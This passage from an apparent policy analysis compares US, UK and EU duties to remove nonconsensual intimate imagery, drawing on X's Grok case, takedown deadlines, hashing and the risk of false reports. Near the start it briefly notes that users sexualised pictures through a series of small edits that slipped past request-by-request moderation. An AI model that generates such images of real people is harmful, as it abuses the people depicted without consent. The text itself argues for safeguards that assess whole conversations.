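The study can't show how much X took down. The researchers left out 1,436 conversations because they could no longer retrieve the images, which either users or X might have deleted. They left out nearly as many conversations as they found to be abusive, so even a modest removal effort by X could have changed the estimate considerably.

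Fontana and colleagues recommend effective reporting mechanisms, independent audits and safeguards that consider the whole conversation. Users often sexualised a picture through a series of small edits, so a moderator who sees only the latest request may not recognise that the edits together sexualise the picture.

### British and European duties

The US rule begins with an individual request, whereas British and European law also make platforms look for risks before anyone complains.

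The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms and search engines to take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content. Mai and colleagues explain that these include NCII, and that a service must take reasonable steps to remove it once aware of it. Guidance from Ofcom, which enforces the act, also covers links to abusive images, so a site can't avoid its duties by linking to files stored elsewhere.

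Ofcom's investigation of X entered its decision phase in October 2026 and also covers how X handles complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). By X's own figures, it had met targets agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of suspected hate and terrorist material more quickly. Those figures do not cover intimate imagery, but they suggest that a regulator can speed up a platform's reviews by setting a target and asking for results.

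The Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* describes new British requirements that extend hash matching for CSAM to more sites, including pornography services. The same technology works for adult images, but moderators would also have to establish whether the person shown had consented.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content and to deal with those reports promptly. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X, in one of its reports, rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item" and considered its controls sufficient, despite calling the area "highly adversarial". X's discussion of protecting minors dealt mostly with children's access to the platform, which leaves out children who appear in images but don't use the platform.

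By early December, neither Britain nor the EU had decided whether X had broken these rules in the Grok case. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs its new ban on nudification tools or needs to enforce the law it already had more vigorously. The new ban covers generators that aren't part of any large platform, but it would add little on X if regulators can't enforce the older duties there.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Online Safety Act (UK) | Digital Services Act (EU) |
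|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the platform's duty | A valid request by or for the person shown | The service's own risk assessment, or learning of illegal content | A notice from anyone, plus risk assessments by the largest platforms |
| Uploader's right to challenge a removal | None in the Act | A complaint to the service | An explanation and, on larger platforms, an internal appeal |
| Maximum fine | $53,088 for each violation | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover |

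### What a removal can't undo

Even a platform that always met the US 48-hour deadline would often act too late. Li and colleagues note that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours. The 48 hours begin only when the platform receives a valid request, so if a victim finds and reports an image three days after it was posted, the platform can leave it up for five days in total without breaking the rule. Fast removal still prevents later viewers from finding the image and gives fewer people the chance to save it.

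Victims also do most of the work of getting images removed. They have to search for the images, document them, report them and keep checking, then start again when an image appears on another site. Li told Hindi that the new law addresses the platforms' failures but leaves this burden on victims. Shared hashes could reduce it, and so could letting a trusted organisation file reports for the victim, which the US Act permits.

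Indicator points out that much nonconsensual intimate imagery circulates in private groups and disappearing messages that victims can't see. Recipients can report an image, but they probably won't if they enjoy it. A messaging company could compare private pictures with hashes of known images, though that would mean checking everyone's messages, and it would still miss new images. Schools and parents may have more influence than any platform over what classmates send one another.

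Some public sites don't cooperate. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on the three websites they studied, even though Ofcom had sent formal information notices to two of them. Their data ended in September 2025, eight months before the US removal duty began, so the sites may have changed. Medeiros and colleagues note that the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers people who share images and the platforms that carry them, but not others who help the abuse continue. For example, the "educators" on the forum they studied can teach newcomers without posting an abusive image.

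Removal probably helps most on mainstream platforms, where a victim's friends, classmates and employers are likely to see the image. Those platforms also have the most to lose from a fine.

### False reports and lawful speech

A person could use a takedown request to silence someone else. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that the US law creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. A platform risks a large fine if it leaves an abusive image online, but has legal immunity if it removes a lawful image in good faith. She worries most about the effect on trans people, sex workers who post consensual material, and political speech that the government dislikes.

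Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, which Pfefferkorn also wrote, says that many civil-society groups warned Congress about abuse of the takedown process. Donald Trump added to that concern by saying in a 2025 speech to Congress that he would use the bill for himself. Pfefferkorn also doubts that the duty to remove duplicates is constitutional.

The large platforms mostly supported the law. The Senate Commerce Committee published a list of supporters that includes Meta, Google, TikTok, Microsoft and the dating companies Bumble and Match Group. Meta told Indicator that it had been complying for several months before the deadline. Big companies already have moderators and hashing systems, so complying costs them less than it costs a small forum, which may find it easier to delete every reported picture than to examine each one.

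Supporters of the TAKE IT DOWN Act can reply that wrongly removing a lawful picture does less harm than leaving an abusive one up. A platform can restore the lawful picture after a few days, but it can't make viewers forget the abusive one. The Act also covers only intimate images, so it doesn't apply to a political cartoon without nudity or sexual content. These are good reasons for a short deadline, but they don't justify giving uploaders no way to object afterwards. Unlike US copyright law, the Act neither lets uploaders contest a notice nor makes people liable for knowingly false claims.

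StopNCII has a similar problem. Its staff never see the images, so they can't tell whether a hash belongs to an intimate picture, and someone could register a lawful photograph to try to get it blocked. Uploaders still have some protection because a moderator at the participating company looks at the matched image before removing it. They would lose that protection if the company skipped this review to save money.

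Congress could give uploaders an appeal without delaying removals. The platform would take the image down within 48 hours, tell the uploader why, and restore it if the uploader showed that the person in it had consented or that it wasn't an intimate image. Uploaders in the EU already have similar rights. Abusers might use appeals to harass victims, so platforms would have to keep the reporter's identity private.

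Unequal enforcement is a separate danger. Pfefferkorn expects platforms close to the Trump administration, especially X, to face few consequences, while politically weaker ones rush to show they are trying. Medeiros and colleagues also warn of selective enforcement. The FTC did send X a reminder, but it carried no penalty, and the agency hasn't yet had to choose publicly whom to fine.

Pfefferkorn wants platforms to include TAKE IT DOWN requests in their transparency reports. If the reports listed how many requests platforms received, accepted and refused, and how long each one took, readers could check whether platforms meet the deadline. The number of images restored after a complaint would give some idea of how often platforms remove lawful images.
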